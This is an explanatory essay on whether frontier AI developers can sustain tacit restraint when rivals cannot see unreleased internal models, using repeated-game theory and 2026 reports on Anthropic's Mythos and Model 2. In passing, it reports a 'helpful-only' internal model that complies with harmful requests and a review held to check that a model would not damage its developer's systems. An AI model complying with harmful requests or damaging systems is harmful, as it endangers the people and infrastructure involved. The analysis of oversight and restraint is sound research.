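# How unreleased internal AI models affect tacit restraint between frontier developers

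## Restraint without an agreement and the threats that sustain it

Under tacit restraint, rivals hold back without an agreement because each expects the others to respond if it doesn't. Economists know the pattern best from markets with a few sellers, who can keep prices high without discussing them. The same logic may apply to frontier AI, where a few companies and state programmes (here called developers) train the most capable models. A developer is racing when it builds capability as fast as it can, and pacing when it keeps to a speed that safety work can match.

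Sellers can usually see a rival's price, but an AI developer can train a strong model and use it internally for months before release, while rivals may know little about it. Can developers hold back together when none of them can see what the others have built? Answering that first requires understanding how restraint works when everyone can see everything.

Some leaders of frontier developers say they would like to slow down. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) write that at the World Economic Forum's Davos meeting in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would favour a pause if every competitor paused, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. But Hassabis gave that answer on a separate panel, according to a newsletter report from that week, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Nobody asked about a universal pause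 when the two men appeared together. In the World Economic Forum's transcript of that session, Hassabis suggested a slightly slower pace, which would need coordination, and Amodei said he preferred Hassabis's longer timelines to his own. *Racing to Ruin* and the Transformer report both attribute the line "I would prefer that" to Amodei, but this transcript and the one accompanying Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) attribute it to Hassabis.

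The shortened version loses a distinction that Amodei drew. He thought an enforceable agreement with geopolitical adversaries would be very hard to get, but he was "very confident that we can work out" the competition between himself and Hassabis if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China.

By September 2026, calls for restraint had become more direct. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report that Amodei advocated pacing the frontier, that Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbents. Developers could instead slow down out of self-interest, without government involvement, but each may expect a rival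 to press ahead.

### One round

Suppose two developers, A and B, are rivals and expect to remain so. In each round, which might last a few months, each chooses whether to hold back or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are the value of a round to each developer, counting both profit and danger.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
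| A races | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and the same is true of B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would not help, since whoever made it would still gain by breaking it.

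Researchers disagree about whether AI development has these payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma that it presents as the basis of the case for racing. It argues that racing is not in the racer's own interest, because it raises several risks, may bring smaller rewards than its advocates suppose, and makes opponents more likely to race as well. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, the answer depends on the level of risk. A firm wants to continue whatever its rival does when risk is low relative to the profits from further development, but when risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. In the table, the high-risk case would mean cutting the lone racer's payoff from 5 to below 3. A developer confident that its rival was holding back would then want to hold back too, even without a threat of retaliation.

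*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies a race in which, in a single round, two unsafe players get 2 each and two safe players get 1 each. Being unsafe is therefore better for the pair as well as tempting for each player. But the risk of disaster builds up over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Once the chance of disaster passes about 13 per cent, both would have done better to be safe.

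Transformer described the chief executives as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, but their statements fit either game. Someone who would sincerely pause if everyone else did might still be tempted to race once the others had stopped. The payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 are based on the assumption that this temptation is real. This is the harder case, in which restraint needs a threat to sustain it.

### The same round, repeated

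Suppose the two developers compete repeatedly, with no known last round. What each does today can affect how the other behaves later, so both have to weigh present gains against future ones. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a developer puts on the next round relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.9 now, and the same payoff a round later is worth 0.81. Impatience lowers δ, and so does any chance that the rivalry will end before the next round.

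Repetition makes trigger strategies possible. A developer using one holds back until it has evidence that the other has raced, and then punishes. In the harshest version, the grim trigger, it punishes by racing forever.

Suppose B follows a grim trigger. If A holds back in every round, its payoffs are worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If A races now, it gets 5 once. B races from the next round on, A can then do no better than race too, and A receives 1 in every later round:

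5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good for A when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and therefore

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

If A deviates by racing while the other still holds back, it gets 2 more in that round and 2 less in every round afterwards. At a discount factor of exactly 1/2, those later losses have a present value of 2, so A is indifferent. At 0.9, restraint is worth 30 to A and deviation only 14, so A holds back. At 0.3, restraint is worth about 4.3 and deviation about 5.4, so A races. Waiting a few rounds before deviating makes no difference, because A faces the same comparison in every round.

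The threat also has to be one that B would carry out. Here B would do so out of self-interest, because once B expects A to race, B gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a related result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a model much closer to AI development. Two firms choose how fast to advance at every moment, while safety advances at a fixed rate. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. As long as the risk is not so high that the threat to race stops being credible, a grim trigger sustains permanent pacing exactly when both firms do better by pacing together than by racing together. The payoff from racing alone doesn't matter, because each firm sees the other's speed continuously and can respond at once. If A and B could do the same, each would compare 3 from mutual restraint with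 1 from mutual racing, and would choose restraint however impatient it was. The round-by-round game requires patience only because A can race for one round before B responds.

### Many possible understandings

The grim trigger is one case of a more general result called the folk theorem. In its basic form, the theorem holds that if players are sufficiently patient and see exactly what the others did, they can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than its punishment payoff. That payoff is 1 in the game above, so the developers could sustain holding back for ever, which gives each of them 3, or taking turns to race alone, which gives each an average of about 2.5. They could also sustain a lopsided cycle in which both hold back for two rounds and A races alone in the third. A would average about 3.7 and B only 2, but B would still do better than 1. Racing in every round also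 remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing its own behaviour alone.

The theorem does not determine which of these outcomes the players will get or how they would reach it, which is a serious gap. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing and pacing are both equilibria in a middle range of risk. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example in that range, in which a slight leader slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival races regardless. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own.

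Farrell (2023), in *The Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies, and "Coordinated Effects"*, argues that repeated-game theory explains how firms keep to a common understanding but does little to explain how they reach one. The theory assumes that the understanding already exists. Under a trigger strategy, rivals punish past conduct, which makes sense for each only because it expects the others to do the same. It would also be rational for all of them not to punish it.

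Firms must also set their triggers at the same point. In Farrell's example, one seller treats any price below $100 as cheating, while another treats any price below $101 as cheating. The first charges $100 in good faith, the second sees a violation, and a price war follows. AI developers could make the same mistake, perhaps more easily, because capability has no equivalent of a posted price. One developer might count only a very large training run as racing, while another objects to any use of AI to speed up AI research. Public calls for pacing may help align these expectations, but developers can want to slow down without sharing a rule about what counts as going too fast.

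Farrell contrasts these deliberate strategies with responses that nobody has to plan. A firm that loses customers to a price cut will tend to cut its own price, regardless of any threats. Such responses matter most where there are few firms. Suppose there are three equal sellers, and one doubles its sales by cutting its price, taking half the sales of each of the others. If both rivals then win back as much as they lost, drawing equally from all other sellers, the first firm loses half its gain. With a hundred sellers it would lose about 1 per cent. Frontier AI is closer to the three-seller case, so a developer that hurries out a product because a rival's release has taken its customers makes racing somewhat less attractive. But an unreleased model takes no customers, so it doesn't trigger this kind of response.

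An agreement would remove some of the guesswork by stating what each party may do, and the parties could add inspections and penalties. Tacit restraint rests only on expectations. It also differs from unconditional caution, the policy of a developer that would hold back even while its rival raced, accepting 0 when it could have had 1. While everyone holds back, an outsider may be unable to tell the three apart. If somebody races, a party to an agreement invokes its terms, a developer practising tacit restraint races in reply, and an unconditionally cautious one keeps holding back. A rival that mistakes tacit restraint for unconditional caution will wrongly conclude that it can race without the other developer racing in reply.

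### What each developer can see

The threshold of 1/2 depends on several conditions besides patience. Both developers must have payoffs in the order given, and know it. They must agree on what counts as racing. They must expect deviations to be punished, even though after a deviation both would gain by skipping the punishment and returning to payoffs of 3 each. The rivalry must also have no known end. If A and B knew that round ten was the last, they would both race in it, because no later round would remain in which to punish them. Restraint in round nine would then earn no reward in round ten, so they would race in round nine too, and by the same reasoning in every round from the first. A developer convinced that the race will soon be permanently decided is in much the same position.

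All of these assumptions can fail for AI developers. Internal models cast doubt on the assumption that each player immediately and accurately sees what the other has just done. In the table, B could hardly miss a deviation, since its own payoff would drop to 0. With real models, B may not be harmed until long after A has begun to race, and until then B has no reason to punish A.

Game theorists sort such situations by what the players can observe. Under perfect monitoring, which the grim trigger calculation assumes, each player sees exactly what all the others did. AI developers would have perfect monitoring if inspectors with full access to every data centre published the details of each training run on the day it began.

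Under noisy public monitoring, everyone sees the same signal, but it is an unreliable guide to what happened. For example, a sudden jump in an independent tester's score for a newly released model might mean that the developer has raced, or only that its researchers found a better method while working at the old pace. Rivals can therefore punish a developer that showed restraint or overlook one that raced. Still, each knows what the others have seen, so they can all tell when a trigger based on the score has been met.

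Under private monitoring, each player has its own signals and does not know what the others saw. Suppose developer A hires an engineer from developer B and learns of a powerful model that B has not released. B does not know that A has learned this. If A then speeds up to punish B, and B finds out, B may mistake the punishment for an unprovoked deviation and start a punishment of its own.

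## What rivals do not know about an unreleased model

An internal model is one that its developer has trained, and may be using, but has not released to the public. Rivals may know that it exists but have little idea how good it is or what its developer is doing with it. They would need to know both before concluding that the developer had raced.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Because the definition depends only on who has access, it covers a modest coding assistant as well as a model far beyond anything on the market, though the paper focuses on the most advanced systems. It uses "system" to mean a model together with the prompts, databases and other parts that shape what it can do. One model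 can therefore be part of several systems, and staff may have a version without the restrictions that customers face. The paper gives the example of the "helpful-only" model, which complies even with harmful requests and which developers keep for research.

"Internal model" is a broader term than "internally deployed system". It also covers finished models that nobody is using and models that a developer shares with a few partners.

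### From training to release

A model can pass through five stages on its way to the public. The developer first trains it, and selected staff then test what it can do and whether it is safe to use. Next, staff across the company use it for research, often on the models that will follow. In a limited release, chosen partners get access on agreed terms. After public release, anyone can try the model, including rivals. The stages can overlap, because staff may start using an early version before the final one is ready, and some models never reach the public.

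Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview went through the first four steps. The model's *System Card* (2026), a document on its abilities and risks, dates most of them. Early signs during training pointed to a very capable model, so for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely. The company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its own computer systems. An early version passed, and staff began using it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave it to partners that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only.

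*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) puts the period of internal availability at "at least six weeks". "At least" is right, because the staff who carried out the review must have had the model before 24 February.

Outsiders got a hint about Mythos before the announcement, when a draft document leaked in March. In it, Anthropic described Mythos as far ahead of every other model in cyber capabilities, according to AI Scroll's *Claude Mythos Nears Release, Eyes on Performance*. On 16 April, the company released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public with a chart in which the new model trailed Mythos Preview, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026).

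Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public on 9 June, under the name Claude Fable 5. It runs on the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The deployment lag, the time between a capability existing inside a developer and its release, was about fifteen weeks, counting from the first wide internal use of Mythos Preview.

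The detection lag is the time between a change in a developer's behaviour and its rivals learning of it. Rivals learned that Mythos Preview existed after five weeks at most because of the leak; without it, the lag would have been six weeks. But rivals can learn that a model exists without learning that its developer has changed pace.

### Four facts that can stay hidden

To judge whether a developer is still holding back, its rivals would want to know whether an internal model exists, how capable it is, what the developer uses it for, and how soon its successor will be ready. Knowing only that the model exists tells them little, because a developer that is holding back also trains models. The model's capability shows how far the developer has got, and its use shows whether it is confined to a test environment or helping to build the next model. The pace of work on the successor is the closest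 of the four to a direct measure of racing, but it is also the hardest to observe because that work is unfinished.

A developer can disclose some of these facts and conceal the rest. In an unusually detailed example, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report revealed two internal models, called Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 was broadly similar to the Mythos models. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and therefore more capable than the model underlying Fable 5, the strongest model Anthropic had put on general sale by the report's cut-off date. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

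Rivals learned that Model 2 existed, but its scores leave its capability unclear. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Model 2 scored only 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, a lead that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, against 50.3 for Mythos 5 and 54.8 for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz suspects that the index understates the model, because Anthropic built it for internal work and did not try to give it a full set of general skills. A rival worried about the pace of development should pay more attention to the research test, which suggests a much larger lead.

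Anthropic disclosed that staff relied heavily on Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A rival would also want to know how much of the company's engineering the model handled, which could be a tenth or most of it based on this list alone.

The speed of the successor's development was the vaguest of the four. Anthropic acknowledged that its models were helping it to develop AI faster, but judged that they had not yet doubled the pace of progress from before such help. A model that would once have taken a year could therefore take anywhere from just over six months to the full twelve. Anthropic was also unsure of this judgement. In April it had said that it held a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview with less confidence than for any earlier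 model. In August it said that its confidence had dropped again, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Even full disclosure would have left rivals uncertain about Model 2, because Anthropic did not know some of these things itself.

All this information was also old when it was published. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. A developer that started racing on 16 July could truthfully have published the same report.

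Disclosure can also be partial because it reaches only some people. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its separate risk report on Mythos Preview, but let its technical employees read them and planned to show them to some outside reviewers. A rival's knowledge may then depend on whom it has hired.

A company can announce its goal and release nothing until it gets there. Stix and colleagues cite Safe Superintelligence, a developer whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence. They think it very likely that every earlier model will stay inside the company. Its rivals can learn nothing from the lack of releases, because they would expect none whether it was moving quickly or slowly.

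### How large the gap has been

There were long gaps between internal use and release before the Mythos models. The table compares the recent cases with three that Stix and colleagues collected. The only evidence for the earliest is one Anthropic employee's statement that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022. If that is true, Anthropic had matched ChatGPT six months before OpenAI launched it. Voice Engine is an OpenAI system that imitates a person's voice from a recording.

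| Model | Inside the developer | Outside the developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic model said to equal ChatGPT | May 2022 | OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 | 6 months |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 6 months before release | Public release in March 2023 | 6 months |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | Finished in late 2022 | Public appearance in early 2024 | Over a year |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Wide use from 24 February 2026 | Partners on 7 April; a public model of the same class on 9 June | 6 weeks; 15 weeks |
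| Model 2 (Anthropic) | In use by 15 July 2026 | Existence disclosed on 14 August; no release planned | Open-ended |

These cases cannot be used to estimate an average, because the table includes only models that somebody chose to disclose. Stix and colleagues stress how little evidence they had. Maheshwari and colleagues say only that developers use their most advanced models internally for "weeks or months" before a possible release, which is about as precise as the available evidence allows.

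A six-month delay in release means a larger gap in capability when AI is advancing faster, so the most recent evidence matters most. In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had released. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that the companies had struggled to make these models safe enough to release, and that many employees no longer believed it could be done.

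The report contains no test scores or model names, so it does not quantify "far more powerful". Alarmed employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter, so their accounts may overstate how widely staff share the fear. There is stronger evidence that more powerful models exist. Mills cites mathematical results that the companies obtained with unreleased systems, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.

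Her sources described two debates, one about whether to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use, and the other about whether to train new ones at all. The difference matters greatly to rivals. A developer that stopped training would be slowing down, but one that only stopped releasing could continue at full speed, and its rivals would lose the evidence they now get from releases. At least for the first few months, the two decisions would look the same from outside.

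### Why developers keep models inside

Most reasons for holding a model back are unrelated to deceiving rivals. Testing takes time, and a model that can find and exploit software flaws needs safeguards before release. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview mainly because of the model's cyber abilities. It also told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them.

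Governments can also intervene. According to the announcements listed alongside Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company had to withdraw Mythos 5 from customers temporarily, and it restored access for a set of US organisations after the government approved and export controls were lifted.

Cost can also delay a release. A very large model may be worth running for a few thousand employees but too expensive to offer to millions of customers, and chips that serve customers can't be used for research. But Stix and colleagues quote an estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and only a few cents per query to run, so the cost of serving it can hardly explain why OpenAI kept it internal for six months.

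Competition also gives developers a reason to withhold a model. A model that can do the work of AI researchers may be worth more to its developer as a researcher than as a product. Selling it would also let rivals use it and show them what is now possible. Stix and colleagues therefore expect that developers may increasingly keep their best systems to themselves. Mowshowitz finds several innocent explanations for withholding Model 2 plausible: it may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or likely to speed up other developers. A developer might want to avoid speeding up others either to slow the race or to win it.

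Keeping a model unreleased does not in itself breach restraint, because pacing concerns the speed of development, which is only loosely connected to launch dates. Suppose developers A and B finish equally strong models on the same day, and neither releases its model for four months. A spends the time testing and does not start on a successor until the tests are done. B immediately puts its model to work on the successor. A is pacing and B is racing, but an outsider who watches only for releases cannot tell the difference. Both can say they are being careful, and B may mean it, since a developer can sincerely think a model too dangerous for the public and still use it to speed up development.

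In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It reported in the same article that Anthropic was withholding Model 2 but not slowing development broadly. An analyst quoted there concluded, as a rival might, that if the others paced themselves while Anthropic did not pause internally, Anthropic would most likely be first to artificial general intelligence. Astra was out by 8 September, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). OpenAI did delay the model, though only briefly, and outsiders could not tell from the length of the delay or the eventual release what it had done with the model in the meantime.

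An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pre-training, the first and largest phase of training, for a recent model so that it could improve security. Delaying training slows development, which makes it better evidence of pacing than a late launch. But rivals could not have seen the delay and have only the company's statement that it happened.

### Partners, filters and results

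The Apollo definition does not neatly fit a model in limited release. Mythos Preview stopped being internal in the strict sense once Anthropic gave outside companies access to it. It was still internal in the wider sense, because the public could not use it. The same is true of Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations.

Sharing a model with partners largely confirms that it exists and gives some indication of how capable it is. About 50 partners used Mythos Preview, and by late May they had found more than 10,000 serious software vulnerabilities with it, according to AI Scroll. But their terms of access restricted them to cybersecurity, so even a partner that was also a rival would not have been allowed to test how well the model did AI research. Partners also see only their own use of a model, so they don't learn how its developer uses it or when the next one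 is due.

Some capability can also stay hidden after a public release. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which is not public, but Fable 5 passes certain requests, including those about cybersecurity, to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic found in its own tests that Fable 5 therefore performs much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, while Mythos 5 scores far higher. A rival that bought access to Fable 5 and tested its hacking ability would mostly be measuring the older Opus 4.8.

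Rivals know other models only by their results. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on 10 August 2026, describes an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis by an "unreleased research version of Claude". The attempt failed, but the model improved a longstanding result on a related problem along the way. By 24 November, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version to prove the hypothesis. Each result proves that an internal model exists and sets a minimum for what it can do in one field.

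It does not identify the model. The August and November results may have come from a single model, with more computing time or better guidance the second time, or Anthropic may have built a much stronger successor in the three and a half months between them. Either the original model or the successor might be Model 2. A rival trying to work out whether Anthropic was racing would need to know whether it had built a new model or got more out of one it already had.

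## How late discovery raises the gain from secret racing

The grim trigger works in the game between A and B because B learns of a deviation as soon as the round ends. Suppose instead that A starts racing in secret and B keeps holding back for L rounds before it finds out. A gets 5 in each of those rounds. After that, both race forever, and A gets 1 per round.

B must also be slow to notice its own losses, so the 0 it gets while A races alone is best read as damage B has suffered but cannot yet see, such as customers it will lose once A's model comes out. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) likewise assumes that players learn their payoffs only when the slowest information arrives.

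A's payoff from the secret race is

5(1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)) + δ^L(1 + δ + δ² + …) = (5 − 4δ^L)/(1 − δ).

Holding back is still worth 3/(1 − δ), so A holds back when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^L, which means

δ^L ≥ 1/2.

With L = 1 this is the original game and the original threshold. Longer lags require more patience.

| Rounds before B reacts (L) | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
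| 2 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 30 to A. Deviation is worth 14 if B reacts after one round. If B takes six rounds to react, deviation is worth 28.7, and A only just holds back. If B takes twelve, deviation is worth 38.7, and A races.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), finds the same thresholds for two sellers whose prices stay fixed for several periods at a time. A seller that undercuts its rival keeps the whole market until the rival can next change its price. The rival sees the price cut at once but cannot respond, so the seller that cheats benefits as much as if the cut were secret.

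### How patient developers need to be

The threshold of 0.89 for a six-month lag applies to a single round. If a round is a month, the equivalent annual threshold is 0.89 to the twelfth power, or 0.25, so a developer would still hold back if it gave next year's profits only a quarter of the weight of this year's. The annual threshold is about 0.09 for a lag of fifteen weeks, the time between the first wide internal use of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. It is 0.5 for a one-year lag and 0.71 for a two-year lag. Companies that discount at ordinary interest rates are far more patient than these thresholds require, so with these payoffs delay alone need not prevent restraint.

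The expected length of the rivalry could matter more than interest rates. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms, either of which may make a breakthrough that drives the other out of the market. If the chance of this is ρ in each period, the discount factor in the threshold becomes δ(1 − ρ). Suppose that developers give next year's profits a weight of 0.9 but think there is an even chance that someone will win the race outright within the year. Their effective annual factor is 0.45, which is high enough to sustain restraint when secret racing is discovered after six months, but not after twelve. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula gives both firms the same chance of the breakthrough whatever they have done before, while a developer that had been racing in secret would have a better chance than its rival.

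The result also depends on the payoff from secret racing. If it were 9 a round instead of 5, the condition would be δ^L ≥ 3/4, and the annual threshold for a six-month lag would rise from 0.25 to 0.56. The payoff after discovery matters at least as much. The table gives A a payoff of 1 once both are racing, which assumes that its months of secret work bring no lasting advantage. If A's head start raised that payoff to 2 a round, restraint would require δ^L ≥ 2/3. If it raised the payoff to 3, A would lose nothing by being caught, so no degree of patience would make it hold back.

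### Lags and the folk theorem

The folk theorem still holds with delays of this kind. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2014), in *Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags*, proved this by dividing the game into interleaved threads. Suppose players learn what happened in any month in time to respond six months later. January, July and the following January then belong to one thread, February and August to another, and so on through six threads. In July, players respond only to earlier Januaries and Julys, all of which they know about by then. Each thread is therefore a repeated game without a lag, but its rounds are six months apart, so its discount factor is δ^6. For A and B, restraint within a thread requires δ^6 ≥ 1/2, as under the lagged grim trigger.

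So if sufficiently patient players can sustain an outcome when information is immediate, even more patient players can sustain it when information is late, as long as the lag has a known upper limit. Fudenberg and colleagues then drop the upper limit. With two players and almost exact signals, the result still holds when lags are random and arbitrarily long, provided there is only a small chance that a signal never arrives. For larger groups that receive noisy signals, their proof relies on players immediately telling each other what they have seen. They leave open whether the two-player result extends to larger groups that cannot communicate.

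In the game between A and B, restraint is much harder to sustain if B may never find out that A is racing. If q is the probability that B never finds out, the condition for restraint becomes (1 − q)δ^L ≥ 1/2. When q is 1/2 or more, no discount factor below 1 is high enough to meet this condition.

Two features of this theory fit AI development badly. First, each signal comes with a date, so a player who learns of a deviation also learns when it happened, but a developer that discovers a rival's powerful internal model may not know when the rival sped up. Second, the players face the same game in every round, which allows the proof to treat the threads separately. But AI capability accumulates, so a month of secret racing in January changes what a developer can do in every later month.

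### Slower reactions in the laboratory

People cooperate less when they have to wait longer to respond. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) paired students at random to play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time. Mutual cooperation paid each student 10, and a student who defected alone got 14 or 18, depending on the version. When the students could switch at any moment and see each other's choices immediately, the median pair spent about 90 per cent of the time in mutual cooperation in most versions. When the minute was divided into eight turns, the rate was less than half as high, and with a single choice per minute it was close to zero. In later sessions the number of turns ranged from two to 60, and cooperation fell almost in a straight line as the turns got longer.

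The students knew when each match would end, so by the usual backward reasoning they should have defected throughout. Friedman and Oprea's explanation is that players risk little by trusting each other when they can react quickly. A player who keeps cooperating for slightly too long loses only the payoff from one brief turn, while a player who defects early may give up most of a minute of cooperation. When reactions are slow, misplaced trust leads to larger losses. B likewise loses more the longer A races undetected, because it gets 0 instead of 1 in each of those rounds. The formula δ^L ≥ 1/2 omits this loss because it covers only A's temptation to race, on the assumption that B trusts A completely. A developer with doubts about its rivals would therefore tolerate a long lag less readily than the formula implies.

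Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, found a similarly gradual effect in a game about when to move. People came close to behaving as if they were taking turns only as the reaction lag grew large, whereas standard theory predicted that any lag at all would make them behave that way.

These experiments tested delay rather than secrecy. By the end of each turn, the students in Friedman and Oprea's experiment saw exactly what their partners had done, and a student's gains in one turn did not make the next turn more profitable.

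### A race in which capability accumulates

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents an early model of the AI race in which discovery depends on chance rather than delay. Teams compete over many rounds for a large final prize and earn a smaller benefit in each round. A team that skips safety work saves money and moves faster but risks a disaster. There is also a fixed chance in each round that its unsafe work is discovered, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

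The chance of exposure mattered mainly in long races, where most of the income came from individual rounds. In short races, the final prize outweighed everything else. When unsafe teams were 1.5 times as fast, for example, safe behaviour spread only if the chance of disaster was above about 78 per cent, and the chance of exposure did not change that threshold. Some teams copy whatever a rival did in the previous round, whether or not the rival was exposed. The model is therefore of little use for studying how secrecy postpones retaliation.

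Fudenberg and Koh study that question in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* by adding a delay to their game of racing and pacing. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and its capability, A, is the total of its past speeds. The safe level of capability, X, rises at a constant rate g between 0 and 1, which the firms cannot change. Once the more capable firm passes X, there is a disaster hazard, λ, which stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above X.

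Before any disaster, firm i earns profits at the rate

exp(αA_i − βA_j),

where A_i is its own capability and A_j is its rival's. Its profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r, so a higher r means less patience. They care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If they also minded the wider harm, pacing would be easier to sustain.

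Pacing means that both firms advance at speed g, exactly in line with safety. There is then no risk of disaster, and profits grow at rate g(α − β). Measured against a firm's initial rate of profit, this is worth

P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race for ever, profits grow faster, at α − β, but the firms are exposed to the hazard. If the hazard is a constant λ, racing is worth

R = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

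Pacing is at least as good as racing when the hazard, λ, is at least as large as the extra growth from racing, (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard varies, Fudenberg and Koh replace it in this comparison with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

In this notation, the condition for a grim trigger to sustain pacing when firms see each other's speed continuously (Proposition 3) is that P is at least as large as R. The threat to race is credible as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α. If a firm's rival is racing and the firm falls one unit of capability behind, its profits drop by a factor of e^α. In return, it avoids at most the hazard accumulated over the time a racing firm takes to move one unit further above safety, which is 1/(1 − g). As long as this saving is no greater than α, the firm does best to race too.

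### The lead that discovery cannot undo

Fudenberg and Koh then add internal models. A firm keeps each new model internal for a fixed time L, then deploys it, and everyone sees how capable it is. Only deployed models earn profits or create risk. Each firm knows its own current progress but sees its rival's progress only as it stood a time L ago. Firms learn about a rival's progress only through deployment, so the deployment lag and the detection lag are the same.

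Suppose both firms have been pacing and one begins to race. For a period of L, the other sees only models built before the deviation and goes on pacing. In that time the deviator advances by L and its rival by gL, so the deviator gains a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival then discovers this and races too, but both firms have the same top speed, so it can only stop the lead from growing. The lead is permanent, unlike A's advantage in the 5-3-1-0 game, which disappeared as soon as B reacted.

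The value of the deviation, B(L), has two parts:

B(L) = ∫ from 0 to L of exp(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + exp(β(1 − g)L) × ∫ from L to ∞ of exp(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds.

Here Λ(s) is the hazard accumulated by time s. The first integral is the value of racing while the rival is still pacing, and the second is the value once the rival has joined in. The factor exp(β(1 − g)L) in front of the second integral is the benefit of the permanent lead. The formula leaves out profits during the first L of calendar time because they come from models the firms had already built and are the same either way.

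When L is 0, B(L) equals R, the value of racing together from the start, and it rises steadily as L grows. Proposition 4 compares B(L) with P and distinguishes three cases.

If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing together beats pacing together, and pacing is unsustainable however short the lag is. If the effective hazard is at least that large and the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, pacing is sustainable for lags up to L*, where B(L*) = P. If the effective hazard is (1 − g)α or more, pacing is sustainable however long the lag is.

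In the middle case, each firm paces until it sees that the other has raced, and then races forever. A firm that discovers a deviation doesn't know how much more its rival has built since, but this does not weaken the threat, because racing is the firm's best response however much its rival has hidden. In the high-risk case, both firms can pace forever without a threat of punishment, because neither would want to endanger its own profits by racing.

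Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag, including in the high-risk case, because a firm that slows down while its rival races at full speed loses profits without making the world any safer.

### A worked example

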